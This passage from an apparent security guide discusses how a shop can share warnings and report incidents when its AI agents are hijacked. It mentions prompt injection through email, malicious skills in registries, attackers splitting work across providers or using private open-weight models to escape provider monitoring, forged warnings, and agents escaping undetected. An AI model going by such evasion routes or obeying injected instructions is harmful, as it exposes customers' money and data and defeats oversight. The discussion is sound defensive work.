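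An agent's identifier makes it easier to warn other services about a hijacked agent, although it doesn't show whether the agent has been hijacked. Under the Shared Signals Framework, which Security Boulevard (2025) describes for user accounts, an identity provider that ends a session sends a signed message to every connected service. The same method could work for agents with their own identities, but the message would reach only services that had already connected.

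Choosing which indicators to share is harder for attacks on agents than for ordinary malware, because an attacker can reword a planted instruction for each target. The bank account that receives the money, the address that collects stolen data and the version of a malicious skill take more effort to change. A useful warning from the shop would list these and the time of the attack, what the agent did, which control failed and how sure the shop is. It would leave out customers' emails and names.

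A false warning can also spread. If one shop mistakenly reports an honest customer's account, ten shops may refuse that customer. Warnings therefore need an expiry date and a way to correct them. Recipients should also treat the text as untrusted input and verify the sender, because a forged warning could persuade shops to shut down their own agents. Many recipients may lack the staff to use even good warnings. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) says that threat intelligence techniques go largely unused because expertise is scarce, and proposes that agents could do some of the work.

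Removing a malicious skill from a registry protects only people who have not yet installed it. SkillsMP's removals left copies in other projects, so a registry would also have to contact everyone who had installed the skill. That requires a list of installations, which would be valuable to competitors and attackers. The fourth entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, supply chain vulnerabilities, covers plugins and tool registries, according to SA Bootcamp's *Your AI Agent Has a Security Problem Nobody's Talking About*. Registries can use the entry to identify the risk, but they still need their own means of scanning skills and notifying users.

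Model providers can already compare sessions from many accounts, as Anthropic did in the 2025 case. But an attacker can divide the work between two providers, or use an open-weight model on a private machine where no provider can monitor it. Providers could exchange short descriptions of attacks instead of conversations, which would better protect privacy but leave less evidence for finding links.

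### Incident reporting in late 2026

The October practices set out the most developed reporting arrangement for agents. After making any reports the law requires, organisations may voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The practices also call on organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders.

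This arrangement doesn't fit the shop's main problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that break an operator's controls. It treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of such an incident. If a stranger's email hijacks the support agent, the shop may have an ordinary cybersecurity incident to report, but not a control incident. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

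An opinion column in TechRadar argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The notification practice addresses part of that criticism. But notification is voluntary unless another law requires it, and an operator that hasn't noticed its agent's escape can't warn anyone. Under the practices, operators should also set up a channel for reports from outsiders, which partly addresses the problem of undetected escapes.

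NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (bulletin, 2 November 2026) announces broader work on incident sharing and on the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide and set up a community where organisations can exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These are still plans, so the shop can't yet use them to warn nine other shops during an attack.

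Until such a scheme exists, the shop has to make its own arrangements. It can write notification deadlines into its contracts with the model, email and payment companies, and keep an emergency contact for each. It can publish an address where outsiders can report its agents' behaviour, and make sure a person reads the reports, including at weekends. In a drill, the staff could ask the payment company to freeze a test account and time the response. If the agent's credentials stop working after 30 seconds but the payment company needs two days to freeze the receiving account, the thief has time to move the money.
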